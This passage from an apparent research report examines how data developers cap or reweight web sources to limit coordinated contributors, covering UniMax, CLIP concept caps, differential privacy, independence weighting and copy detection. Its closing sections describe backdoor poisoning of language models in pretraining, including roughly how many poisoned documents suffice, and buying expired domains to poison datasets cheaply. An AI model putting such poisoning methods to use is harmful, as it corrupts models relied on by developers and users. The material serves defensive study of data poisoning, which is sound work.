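High temperatures create a problem for the smallest languages, because training repeats their text too often. In mC4, a multilingual web corpus, English had over 92,000 times as many characters as Yoruba, the smallest language. At a temperature of 3.33, English receives only about 31 times as many draws, so a Yoruba passage appears about 3,000 times as often as an English one. With a budget of a trillion tokens, training would go through the smallest languages more than a hundred times. Chung and colleagues tested models of three sizes and found that the largest clearly overfitted on Yoruba, meaning that it learned the training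 text so closely that it became worse at predicting new text. The middle one overfitted slightly, and the smallest did so only after longer training.

Their alternative, UniMax, divides the training budget as evenly as possible among languages, but never goes through any language's data more than *N* times. The procedure starts with the smallest language and checks whether an equal share of the remaining budget would exceed *N* passes. If so, the language gets *N* passes, and the rest of the budget is left for the others. Suppose three languages hold 1, 10 and 100 billion characters, the budget is 60 billion and *N* is 4. An equal share would be 20 billion, which is more than four passes through the first language, so it gets 4 billion. The other two then receive 28 billion each. UniMax did better than temperature sampling on a range of multilingual tests, and the advantage persisted in larger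 models.

UniMax limits both the share of a large source and the repetition of a small one. A developer who only reduces the weight of large sources must fill the gap, most obviously by repeating small ones more often. *Balanced Data Sampling for Language Model Training with Clustering* (2024) tested a limit on repetition using mathematical and scientific text, which it sampled by cluster. Allowing each document to appear at most five times gave nearly the best results. A limit of one gave worse results, as did limits above ten. Wettig and colleagues set a similar limit when they optimised their mixture of web topics and formats, considering only mixtures in which no category exceeded 6.5 times its natural share.

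Setting a minimum weight for every source also limits how large any one weight can be. *XDoGE* (Lacunza, Gonzalez-Agirre and colleagues, 2025) used a small model to set the weights of web text and Wikipedia text in six languages, including Basque and Galician. Without a minimum, some weights fell close to zero early in training. The small model was then trained on almost nothing from those sources, so their weights could not recover. A minimum of 0.02 per source prevented this. It also capped each of the twelve sources at 0.78, because the other eleven had to hold at least 0.22 between them. This cap is very loose, and it would be looser still if the sources were websites, because the minimum has to be smaller than one divided by the number of sources, which is close to zero for millions of web domains.

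### Caps on visual concepts

The clearest test of a hard cap on web data comes from models that learn to match images with captions. OpenAI assembled 400 million image-caption pairs for its 2021 model CLIP by searching for 500,000 words and phrases and including up to 20,000 pairs for each. It did not release the data, but *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie et al., 2023) rebuilt the procedure on Common Crawl.

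They found 1.6 billion pairs whose captions contained at least one of the listed phrases. The 16,000 most frequent phrases, 3.2% of the list, accounted for 94.5% of all matches. "Photo" alone matched 54 million captions, while 114,000 phrases matched none. If a phrase *e* has n(e) matches and the threshold is *t*, the program selects a pair on behalf of that phrase with probability:

p(e) = min(1, t / n(e))

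A caption usually matches several phrases, and the pair is kept if any of them selects it. With *t* at 20,000, a caption that matches only "photo" has about one chance in 2,700 of being kept. If it also names a plant with 5,000 matches, the pair is always kept. The limit therefore removes most pairs whose captions match only common phrases and keeps those whose captions also match a rare one.

Xu and colleagues then trained identical models for the same number of steps on capped and uncapped data.

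| Threshold | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average of 26 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 65.5% | 57.5% |
| 20,000 | 65.5% | 58.2% |
| 35,000 | 65.4% | 57.8% |
| No cap (1.6 billion pairs) | 61.9% | 56.6% |

The cap discarded three quarters of the pairs, yet the model's accuracy rose by 3.6 percentage points on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects. The exact threshold mattered much less than having one. Accuracy rose from 50.8% to 63.4% on bird species, but fell from 77.0% to 70.7% on car models and from 58.2% to 41.5% on handwritten digits. A cap moves capacity from common things to rare ones, so it can lower accuracy on tasks that rely on the common ones.

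The experiment also offers evidence on whether to delete text or sample it less often. In one version, Xu and colleagues kept the whole pool and applied the probabilities during training, so different pairs from the frequent phrases could appear at different times. This raised the ImageNet score to 66.1% and the average to 58.5%. The gain is small, but one would expect it, since a large source can still supply varied material under a cap.

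A threshold that works for one pool may fail for another. When Xu and colleagues moved to a larger pool, they raised *t* to 170,000 so that phrases below the threshold still accounted for 6% of all matches. *MetaCLIP 2* (Chuang, Li and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to text in more than 300 languages and used the same 6% to calculate a separate threshold for each. The model scored 61.1% on ImageNet when the English threshold was applied to every language and 64.7% with separate thresholds. The English threshold was too high for small languages, so it left their most frequent phrases almost unrestricted. But results on tests in other languages barely changed, so most of the measured benefit was in English.

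*MicroCLIP* (2026) applies the method to microscope images, with a threshold of 5,000 for each combination of cell structure and cell line. None of these caps depends on who published an image, so a single website could supply all 20,000 pairs for a phrase.

### Which sources a cap would affect

Before a developer sets any limit, Common Crawl has already capped the number of pages it takes from each domain, with higher caps for well-connected domains. The August 2026 crawl took about 65 pages per registered domain on average. But the caps apply to each crawl separately, so a developer who combines a hundred crawls can get up to a hundred times the cap from one domain. A news site can have new articles in every crawl, while a finished archive has only the same pages, and deduplication across crawls removes the repeats.

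By Wettig and colleagues' count, capping what remains at a thousand documents per web domain would affect about one domain in 800. Such a cap appeals to developers because they could limit the largest publishers and leave nearly everyone else alone, but it would do nothing about an operator who has only a few documents on each of many domains.

Those few large sources can hold much of the text. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls of German academic websites and counted tokens by host. A host is the full network name of a site, so two departments of one university may be two hosts. For web pages, 37 hosts supplied half of the tokens. PDF files were less concentrated, with 162 hosts supplying half. The crawls started from only about 150 institutional domains, so some concentration was inevitable, and the open web is probably more evenly spread.

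The same collection shows why the unit of a cap matters. The largest host supplied 9.3% of the web-page tokens but only 0.09% of the documents. Its roughly 100,000 documents averaged more than 200,000 tokens each, the length of a long book, while the collection's median web page had 337. A cap of 100,000 documents would remove almost none of this host's text, whereas a cap on tokens would cut it first. Idahl and colleagues imposed neither cap but published the host of every document so that users can cap or reweight the largest hosts.

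### Caps in the invented corpus

In the invented corpus, the operator has five documents on each of its 40 domains. A cap of three documents per web domain reduces its total from 200 to 120. The archive keeps three documents, and the other sites keep all 40 of theirs. The corpus shrinks from 300 documents to 163, and the operator's share rises from 67% to 74%.

| Rule | Operator's weight | Archive's weight | Other sites' weight | Operator's share | Archive's share |
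|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 200 | 60 | 40 | 67% | 20% |
| Cap of 3 per web domain | 120 | 3 | 40 | 74% | 1.8% |
| Cap of 1 per web domain | 40 | 1 | 40 | 49% | 1.2% |
| Square root per web domain | 89.4 | 7.7 | 40 | 65% | 5.6% |
| Cap of 3 per owner | 3 | 3 | 40 | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Square root per owner | 14.1 | 7.7 | 40 | 23% | 13% |

The cap has this effect because the largest web domain belongs to the archive. Any cap from 3 to 59 documents per web domain gives the operator a larger share than no cap at all. The worst cap is 5, which removes 55 of the archive's documents and none of the operator's, raising the operator's share to 82%. Even a cap of one leaves the operator with almost half of the corpus. The square root is gentler on the archive and slightly reduces the operator's share, but it also gives the operator's documents more weight when they are spread across domains. The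 200 documents have a weight of 89.4 on 40 domains, compared with 14.1 if they were all on one.

Deduplicating first does not remove the problem. If deduplication leaves the operator with only its four base articles, on different web domains, a cap of three then cuts the archive from 60 documents to three and raises the operator's share from 3.8% to 8.5%.

A cap per owner works far better, reducing the operator's share to 6.5% even if every version has been reworded enough to escape deduplication. But the developer has to know that the 40 domains have one owner, and the cap also reduces the archive to three documents, because its owner faces the same limit. The forty unrelated sites, which supplied 13% of the original documents, would now supply 87%.

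The corpus in the example covers only one subject, with 300 documents, so a cap of a thousand documents per web domain, set for an entire web corpus, would not affect any of its sources. A cap low enough to affect them would, if applied to the entire web corpus, reduce every large reference work to a handful of pages. A developer could instead calculate a limit for each subject from the amount of text about it, much as Chuang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each language. This would require sorting documents into narrow subjects, because a few dozen categories would not isolate a subject this small.

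### Bounded contributions in differential privacy

The strictest form of the idea comes from research on privacy. Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that a trained model would have been almost equally likely to turn out the same way without a given person's data. In the user-level version, "a person's data" means everything the person supplied. Let D be a dataset, D′ the same dataset without one user, and *S* any set of possible results. The training procedure *M* satisfies the guarantee at level ε if:

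P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

and if the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε means a stricter guarantee. Although the purpose is to keep a model from revealing what someone wrote, the inequality also limits how far that person can change the model on purpose.

To provide the guarantee, the developer needs to limit what each user can contribute, which is called contribution bounding. In a common method, the developer keeps at most *K* examples per user, shrinks each example's adjustment to the model to a fixed size *C* if it is larger, and adds the adjustments together. Removing one user can then change the sum by at most *K* × *C*. The developer adds random noise in proportion to *K* × *C* to hide whether any one user's data was included.

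In *Bounding User Contributions* (2019), Amin, Kulesza and colleagues analysed the trade-off in choosing *K*. With a high limit, protecting users who have a lot of data requires a lot of noise, even if most users have little, and this noise increases the variance of the result. A low limit requires less noise, but the developer discards data, which biases the result towards users who contributed little. They showed that the best value generally lies between the extremes and depends on measurable properties of the dataset, and that some error from protecting privacy remains however much data the developer collects.

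Suppose a developer wants to publish how many documents in the invented corpus make some claim, treats each web domain as a user, and sets ε to 1. The standard method adds noise with an average size of *K*/ε. To keep all 300 documents, *K* must be 60, so the noise averages 60, or 20% of the total. If *K* is 3, the noise averages 3, less than 2% of the 163 documents that remain, but 57 of the archive's 60 documents no longer count.

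Many texts belong to more than one person. An email has a sender and recipients, and a news agency report belongs to both the agency and the newspaper that prints it. Ganesh, McKenna and colleagues examined this case in *It's My Data Too* (2025). Their basic procedure goes through the examples and keeps each one only if everyone connected with it is still below the limit. In most of their tests, more elaborate ways of choosing did little better. CLIP used the opposite rule, keeping a pair if any one of its phrases selected it. If forty newspapers print an agency's reports and the limit is three, the agency's limit allows only three of those reports into the data. But this works only if the developer has recorded the agency as a contributor.

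The guarantee also weakens when contributors act together. Removing *k* users applies the inequality *k* times, so the factor for the whole group is e^(kε). Suppose the model would have a 1% chance of learning to repeat a certain claim without the operator's domains. With ε at 0.1, one domain can raise that chance to at most 1.1%, and forty can raise it to at most 55%. With ε at 1, five domains are enough to push the calculated limit above 100%, where it rules nothing out. These are upper limits, and the operator's real effect might be much smaller. Many practical methods also allow a small probability, δ, that the guarantee fails, and this allowance also grows with the size of the group.

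An ordinary cap weakens more slowly, since forty domains have only forty times the allowance of one. Both depend on each source the developer counts acting independently of the others. If the developer could treat the operator as a single user, the limit at ε = 0.1 would be 1.1% again, however many domains the operator had registered.

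## The view that origins should be counted, not documents

A cap limits each source separately, regardless of any connections between sources. Independence weighting instead gives a group of sources less weight the more their texts depend on one another, so forty websites that repeat one article together count for little more than a single site.

The argument for this view is that a second person's agreement supports a claim only to the extent that they could have disagreed. Suppose two witnesses are each right 70% of the time about a yes-or-no question, and nothing else favours either answer. If they reached the same answer separately, the chance that it is right is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or 84.5%. If the second repeated the first, the chance is still 70%, because the second would have repeated a wrong answer just as readily. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of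 three analysts who expect a company to default, one because of its audited accounts, one because of its bank payments and one after talking to its suppliers. Three others write different arguments for the same forecast, but all of them rely on one credit-rating report. The first group has far more evidence behind its forecast, although both groups produce three reports.

A result from information theory puts a limit on what copies can add. Let Θ be the truth about some question, E the original evidence and Y all the texts that people derived from it. Then:

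I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one thing reveals about another. However many texts descend from a piece of evidence, together they cannot reveal more about the truth than the evidence itself does. But one text may leave out part of the evidence and another may supply it, so the rule does not justify keeping a single document per origin.

A developer could object that training does more than weigh testimony. It also has to teach a model grammar, style and common knowledge, and for these the number of copies may be a useful clue to what people read. Counting only origins also discards some evidence. Forty editors who reprint an agency report have each judged it worth printing, and a few may have checked it, so their agreement is some evidence for the report, though much less than forty separate investigations would provide. Independence weighting therefore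 needs a measure that allows for partial dependence.

### The effective number of sources

The usual measure is the effective number of sources, the number of fully independent sources that would carry the same evidence as a dependent group. To derive it, suppose that *n* sources each estimate a quantity, such as the size of a crowd. Every estimate has an error with variance *v*, and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the average estimate is then:

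(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r)

The average of *k* independent estimates would have a variance of v/k. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The effective number is *n* when r = 0 and 1 when r = 1. Dividing the numerator and denominator by *n* gives 1 / (r + (1 − r)/n). Since (1 − r)/n cannot be negative, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, however many sources are in the group.

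| Number of sources | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 1.95 |
| 200 | 200 | 9.6 | 3.3 | 1.99 |
| Ceiling, 1/r | none | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.5, publishing 200 texts instead of 40 gains almost nothing. Kazdan and colleagues proposed a formula of the same form for repeated meanings.

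Bara traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling and attributes the ceiling to the error that all the reports share. Each report contains the original source's error and its writer's error in reading that source. If the writers misread independently, *r* is the source's share of the total error variance. Averaging more reports reduces the error from misreading but leaves the source's error unchanged.

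Bara tested this with a small language model that read invented memos about companies' revenue and estimated the totals. A program then combined the estimates and calculated a range that should have contained the true figure 95% of the time. With one estimate per memo, it did so 94.0% of the time. When the program treated 32 estimates from the same memo as independent, the range became much narrower and contained the true figure only 26.3% of the time. Treating 16 estimates as independent did not cause this problem when each came from a different memo.

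Allowing for the shared memo corrected most but not all of the overconfidence, because the model tended to misread a given memo in the same way each time. The correlation between its reading errors was about 0.72. On Bara's estimates, this raises *r* from 0.33 to about 0.81, so 32 reports on one memo are worth about 1.2 independent reports. Similarly, if an operator has one language model write all its articles, they may share the model's mistakes even if they start from different evidence.

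### Three reports from one source

The formula is exact for estimates whose errors follow a normal distribution with equal correlations. Claims in text are more often true or false, and for those the result differs somewhat. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) works out an exact case where every report is right 65% of the time. A source answers a yes-or-no question, and three reports repeat its answer, each with some chance of reversing it by mistake. The dependence is the correlation between whether one report is right and whether another is.

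At a dependence of 0.3, the source is right with probability 0.7490 and each report reverses its view with probability 0.1988. All three reports can be right in two ways. Either the source was right and no report reversed its view, or the source was wrong and every report did:

0.7490 × 0.8012³ + 0.2510 × 0.1988³ = 0.387

All three are wrong if the source was wrong and no report reversed its view, or if the source was right and every report did:

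0.2510 × 0.8012³ + 0.7490 × 0.1988³ = 0.135

Three agreeing reports from this source are therefore 2.87 times as likely to be right as wrong. For a single report, the ratio is 0.65 / 0.35, or 1.86. These ratios multiply when reports are independent, so we divide their logarithms to find that the three reports are equivalent to ln 2.87 / ln 1.86 = 1.70 independent ones. The second report adds 0.53 of an independent report, and the third adds only 0.18.

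| Dependence | Exact worth of three agreeing reports | Worth by the formula | Chance that they are right, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 3.000 | 86% |
| 0.3 | 1.702 | 1.875 | 74% |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 1.364 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 65% |

The formula overstates the evidence between the two extremes, but the error is small compared with the difference between three reports and one. The simple formula is therefore good enough for weighting documents if the developer knows how dependent they are on each other.

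Dependence reduces the value of the three reports only when they all agree. If two agree and the third contradicts them, the three together count as exactly one independent report at any dependence below 1. The contradicting report cancels one of the others, and the remaining one keeps its full weight because the disagreement shows that at least one report departed from the source's view.

Shao and colleagues also calculated how much error simpler rules introduce. In their test, two independent sources issue three reports each, and each rule turns the six reports into a probability. The figures are the average squared difference between that probability and the exact one, so lower is better.

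| Dependence | Count every report | Count only the earliest report per source | Count the majority view of each source once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0447 | 0.0188 |
| 0.3 | 0.0092 | 0.0235 | 0.0052 |
| 0.6 | 0.0209 | 0.0117 | 0.0012 |
| 1 | 0.0296 | 0 | 0 |

At a dependence of 0.3, counting every report does less damage than keeping one per source. Deduplication therefore suits near-verbatim copies, where the dependence is close to 1. For texts that share an origin but contain some independent work, reducing each text's weight preserves more of the evidence. Using the majority view works better than keeping the earliest report at every dependence below 1, but someone must first establish each text's claims.

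### Detecting copies by their errors

All of this assumes that the developer knows how dependent the sources are. Database researchers have worked on estimating dependence since the 2000s as part of truth discovery, the problem of deciding which value to believe when websites contradict one another. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) presented an influential method that gives copiers a smaller vote and identifies them mainly by the mistakes they share with other sources.

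A companion paper, *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (2009), illustrates the idea with five sources that list where researchers work. Three give the same wrong employers, while the other two agree only on correct ones. Copying is much more likely among the three, because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones. Careful sources often agree on the right answer without any contact, but they seldom choose the same wrong one. *Data Fusion* (2015) points out that overlap alone can mislead. Two accurate sources may share most of their data without copying, and a copier may take only a small part of its data from another source.

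*Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015) gives a worked score for a single shared value. Let *s* be the chance that a copier copies any given item. The score compares the probability of the agreement if one source may have copied with its probability if both answered independently:

score = ln(1 − s + s × P(one) / P(both))

P(one) is the chance that the source being copied gives a value of this kind, right or wrong. P(both) is the chance that two independent sources arrive at the same one. In the example, *s* is 0.8, both sources are right only 20% of the time, there are 50 possible wrong answers, and the shared value has a 1% chance of being true. Then:

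P(one) = 0.01 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.8 = 0.794

P(both) = 0.01 × 0.2² + 0.99 × 0.8² / 50 = 0.0131

The score is 3.89, so this one agreement multiplies the odds of copying by about 49. A disagreement counts against copying and scores ln(1 − s), or −1.6.

The difference between shared errors and shared truths as evidence of copying is larger when the sources are more reliable. If both sources are right 80% of the time and the other numbers stay the same, a shared value that is almost certainly false scores 3.1 and one that is almost certainly true scores 0.18, so about seventeen shared truths are as much evidence of copying as one shared error.

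The method then discounts the copiers' votes. *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (2014), which tested a dozen such methods, gives the rule.

 The program counts the sources in turn, and each source's vote is the product, over all the sources already counted, of:

1 − c × d

where *c* is the chance that a copier copied the value in question and *d* is the estimated probability that the two sources are dependent. With *c* at 0.8 and *d* at 0.9, the first source has one vote, the second 0.28 and the third 0.08. However many copies follow, the group never has more than 1/0.72, or about 1.4 votes. This is the same ceiling as 1/r, with c × d in place of the correlation.

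Detecting copies by their errors requires knowing which values are true, which in turn depends on knowing who copied. To handle this circularity, Dong and colleagues' procedure first takes the most common value as true, estimates the dependence between sources on that basis, recounts the votes with copiers discounted, and repeats the estimate and recount until the results settle.

The method's weak point is the initial majority vote. If the operator in the invented corpus makes a false claim in most of its 200 documents, the procedure starts by accepting the claim as true. The operator's shared errors then look like shared truths, which are weak evidence of copying. Enough of them could still expose the operator, because the small scores add up, but the method works worst when coordinated contributors already hold the majority.

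It may also be unclear who copied from whom. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) lists harder patterns, such as several sources that copy from the same one, or one that copies from another copier. Some later methods therefore look at the order in which sources update their values, or at who follows whom on Twitter. These methods also need a table of sources and values. Training documents are prose, so a developer would first have to extract comparable claims from billions of pages, which would introduce more errors.

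### Why similar wording is a poor substitute

Bara proves that developers cannot, in general, estimate dependence from text similarity alone, which MinHash and embeddings already measure. Two agreeing reports look the same whether the second witness copied the first or reached the same answer independently, but the probability that the answer is correct is 70% if the second witness copied and 84.5% if not. Any rule that uses only the reports must give the same probability in both cases, so it is off by at least 7 percentage points in one of them.

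Bara also tested how badly similarity can mislead. For each of 200 invented companies, the language model wrote four reports, based either on one memo or on four independent ones. A program then replaced the explanations in the reports with template text, in either similar or different wording, and left the estimates unchanged. A second program grouped the reports by their embeddings to guess how many independent sources there were. Changing the wording moved its average guess by 1.4 groups, while changing the number of memos from one to four moved it by 0.04.

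Every similarity threshold either merged at least 84.6% of the pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the pairs from the same memo. Bara designed the templates to make wording a misleading guide to origin, so the program would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary text. But an operator who rewords articles to escape deduplication creates much the same mismatch between wording and origin.

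Knowing the recorded origins of documents helps a great deal, but it doesn't fully establish whether they are independent. Two datasets may sample the same population, and two apparently separate documents may both rely on a source that neither mentions. Bara adds that if independent evidence gets more weight, contributors gain by hiding what they have in common.

### Where training already uses such weights

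Biologists have weighted training data by relatedness for longer than language model developers have. Statistical models of a protein family learn from versions of a protein found in many species, but databases hold hundreds of near-identical sequences from much-studied organisms and few from others. A common remedy is to divide each sequence's weight by the number of sequences in the collection that are at least 80% identical to it, including itself, so that fifty close relatives together count as one. Meta's 2022 protein language model ESM-2 used a related method, drawing its training sequences evenly across clusters of similar proteins.

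This did not remove the effects of uneven sampling. Frances Ding and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2024 that protein language models rate proteins from some species as more likely than the corresponding proteins from others, and traced this bias to the databases' uneven coverage of the tree of life. When researchers use such a model to improve a protein, the bias can pull the design towards well-covered species and away from useful properties such as heat tolerance. Balancing clusters of similar sequences evidently doesn't balance the species they come from. Balancing clusters of similar web text could likewise leave one owner with far more weight than another.

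FoolsGold, which Clement Fung, Chris Yoon and Ivan Beschastnikh proposed in 2018, applies the idea to people who may be acting together. It is a defence for federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send a server only their proposed changes. An attacker can enrol under many names and send harmful changes from each. FoolsGold gives a participant less weight the more closely the direction of its accumulated changes matches another participant's. The server doesn't need to know who the participants are or how many attackers there are.

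Its failures follow from the same assumption. A lone attacker resembles no other participant, so it keeps full weight. Several attackers can make their changes look different by adding noise that cancels out when the server sums the changes. Honest participants with similar data may lose weight because they look alike, as the archive's documents in the invented corpus might.

Among language model corpora, CuraWeb comes fairly close to independence weighting by using a diversity score, while K2-V2 does the opposite and weights documents by duplicate count. Neither developer estimated how much agreement between sources reflects a common origin, which the formula requires.

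### Whether models discount dependent reports themselves

Developers would have less need to discount dependent sources in training data if language models could recognise and discount them on their own. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether models can do this by putting reports into a prompt, and the results differed greatly between models.

Shao and colleagues told six models exactly how the reports had come about and asked for a probability. Without any further instruction, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer in nearly all of 2,976 cases. Three others gave dependent reports too much weight. When the three reports from a source were fully dependent and deserved the weight of one, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them the weight of 2.9 reports, Qwen2.5-32B 3.4 and Gemma 3 27B 5.5. GPT-6 Luna instead stayed too close to the starting odds.

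An instruction to count each source only once improved Haiku's answers when the reports were fully dependent and made them worse when the reports were independent. Opus and Sol were already right, so the instruction could only make their answers worse or have no effect. The prompts also contained far more information than a reader normally has. Opus and Sol matched the exact answer in all 998 cases when given the numbers, but in a follow-up test that described the dependence only in words, Opus matched it in 319 cases and Sol in 435.

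Good results on such calculations may not carry over to ordinary judgements. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models short scenarios with conflicting reports and changed one feature at a time, such as whether the reports on one side rested on independent observations. In the main set of 300 scenarios, changing independence shifted GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one. GPT-6 Sol's choices depended far more on which source had the better record and on when the reported events took place. A model could also recognise a relevant feature without using it. Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet its choices did not change at all when the researchers swapped the two sources' records.

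Repetition alone can also outweigh a model's preference for better sources. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting facts about invented people, places and organisations. The models generally preferred a government source to a social media user, but all of them switched to the user's version when the user's table of facts appeared twice under the same username. The average shift was 30 percentage points when both copies came from one user and 34 when they came from two. When a single copy carried both usernames, the shift was only 6 points and the models kept their original preference. The repeated text evidently had much more effect than the number of people behind it.

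Telling the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but often not enough to restore the original preference. Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. Together with a prompt about credibility, the training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

A model may respond less to later reports without having recognised that they share an origin. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found that successive pieces of evidence had less effect than the sum of their separate effects, and that their order mattered. They also found that models accept a wrong answer more readily if they already leaned towards it. An operator whose claims had already reached a model through its training data might therefore find it easier to persuade the model of them in a prompt.

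None of these experiments tested whether models discount dependent documents during training. In a prompt, the reports appear together, often with their sources named, whereas in training, copies of an article may be scattered among trillions of tokens, usually with no record of their common origin. Each copy also adjusts the model separately. Kandpal and colleagues' results on verbatim recall suggest that repetition in training does the opposite of discounting, at least for wording. A model that reasons well about copies in a prompt may therefore still have learned a false claim from copies scattered through its training data.

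### Independence weighting in the invented corpus

A developer can turn the effective number into sampling weights by multiplying each document's weight by its group's n_eff/n. Suppose the developer of the invented corpus estimates *r* at 0.5 for the operator's documents, 0.1 for the archive's (because they share an author's habits and possible errors), and 0 for the forty unrelated sites. The operator's 200 documents then count as 200 / (1 + 199 × 0.5), or 1.99, and the archive's 60 as 60 / (1 + 59 × 0.1), or 8.7.

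| Estimate of *r* for the operator | Estimate of *r* for the archive | Operator's effective number | Archive's effective number | Operator's share | Archive's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.99 | 8.7 | 3.9% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.6 | 8.7 | 16% | 15% |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 66.9 | 8.7 | 58% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.99 | 1.97 | 4.5% | 4.5% |

With good estimates, the operator's share falls from 67% to 3.9%. Deduplication achieves about the same if the copies are near-verbatim, but this reduction holds even if the operator has reworded every document. The archive also does better than under a cap of three documents per owner, which left it with 6.5%. Its share is still below the original 20%, and training draws each of its documents about a seventh as often as a page from one of the unrelated sites.

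The result depends heavily on the estimates of *r*, and underestimating the operator's *r* changes its share far more than overestimating it. If the developer sets the operator's *r* at 1 instead of 0.5, its share falls from 3.9% to 2.0%, but at 0.01 the share rises to 58%. Bara suggests conservative methods when the dependence is unknown, which here would mean assuming a high *r* until there is evidence of independence. But if the developer also assumes 0.5 for the archive, the archive's 60 separate facts receive no more weight than the operator's four articles.

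A developer could easily arrive at an estimate of 0.01. The operator's 200 documents form 19,900 pairs, of which only 400 are on the same web domain. If the developer correctly assigns a correlation of 0.5 to documents on the same domain but mistakes the 40 domains for unrelated sites, the average correlation is 0.01.

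## The objection that coordinated contributors can stay under any limit

Caps and independence weights apply to sources that a developer can tell apart. Critics object that coordinated contributors can keep each of their sources below any limit and still change the model. The objection depends on two premises: that a small number of documents can alter a model's behaviour, however large the rest of the data, and that a new identity on the web costs very little. If both are true, a cap mainly determines how many identities the contributors have to register.

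### How few documents can be enough

Most of the evidence for the first premise concerns backdoors. A backdoor is trained behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase, so ordinary tests rarely reveal it. In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published experiments with a backdoor that made models produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double that amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which produced 72 models.

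They measured success by how much the perplexity of the generated text rose when the trigger was present. A rise of 50 meant visible damage. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, while 100 documents did not reliably produce the backdoor in any model. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If success had depended on the documents' share of the tokens, the largest model would have needed about 5,500 documents.

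The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two other settings. An existing model with 6.9 billion parameters learned to switch from English to German after seeing a similar number of poisoned examples, whether they made up 0.1% or 5% of the data. In fine-tuning, where a developer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to a backdoor that disabled the model's refusals.

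The behaviours in the pretraining experiments were simple, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The AI developer Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the study, cautioned that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study also did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw model into an assistant. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) had found that a similar gibberish backdoor survived post-training when 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

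A more harmful behaviour seems to need many more documents. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned text could make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands on a computer, run an attacker's command. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens each, then gave them full post-training on clean data. In the main experiments they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens, or about 500,000 documents. When the trigger was a certain kind of ordinary file path, larger models were more vulnerable. The largest issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model issued the command on only 10.5% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, the rare string still worked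 on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run.

*SilentCall* (2026) varied the number and the share of poisoned examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even where poisoned examples made up almost half of the data. Reliable backdoors became common from about 1,000 examples. The first premise is therefore well supported for backdoors, but the number needed varies greatly with the behaviour and the stage of training. This variation matters because caps are much better at stopping half a million documents than at stopping 250.

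### The price of an identity

The second premise is older than language models. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research analysed networks in which strangers' computers store files for one another. Such a network protects a file by giving copies to several participants, which helps only if they are different people. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, participants can test one another with tasks that use up some resource, such as computing time. But the tasks must be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so someone with ten times that participant's resources can pass under ten names. If the tests take place at different times, that person can reuse the same resources to pass under any number of names. Douceur concluded that without a central authority one participant can always pose as many, except under unrealistic assumptions.

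Domain registrars ensure that no two people hold the same name at once, but they do not certify that two names belong to two different people. For a developer who counts web domains, the registration fee is in effect the only test of identity. If a domain costs $10 a year, which a hobbyist can afford, an operator with $840 can hold 84 for a year.

Taking over domain names that a dataset already lists can be cheaper still. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined ten image collections whose maintainers publish only a list of web addresses, leaving each user to download the images. Some of the addresses were on expired domains that were for sale. For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 images. In a simulation on their own computers, the researchers replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025%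 of that collection, and the resulting model misclassified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also bought a few of the expired domains and counted over 800 downloads in six months that a hostile owner could have affected. They found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack.

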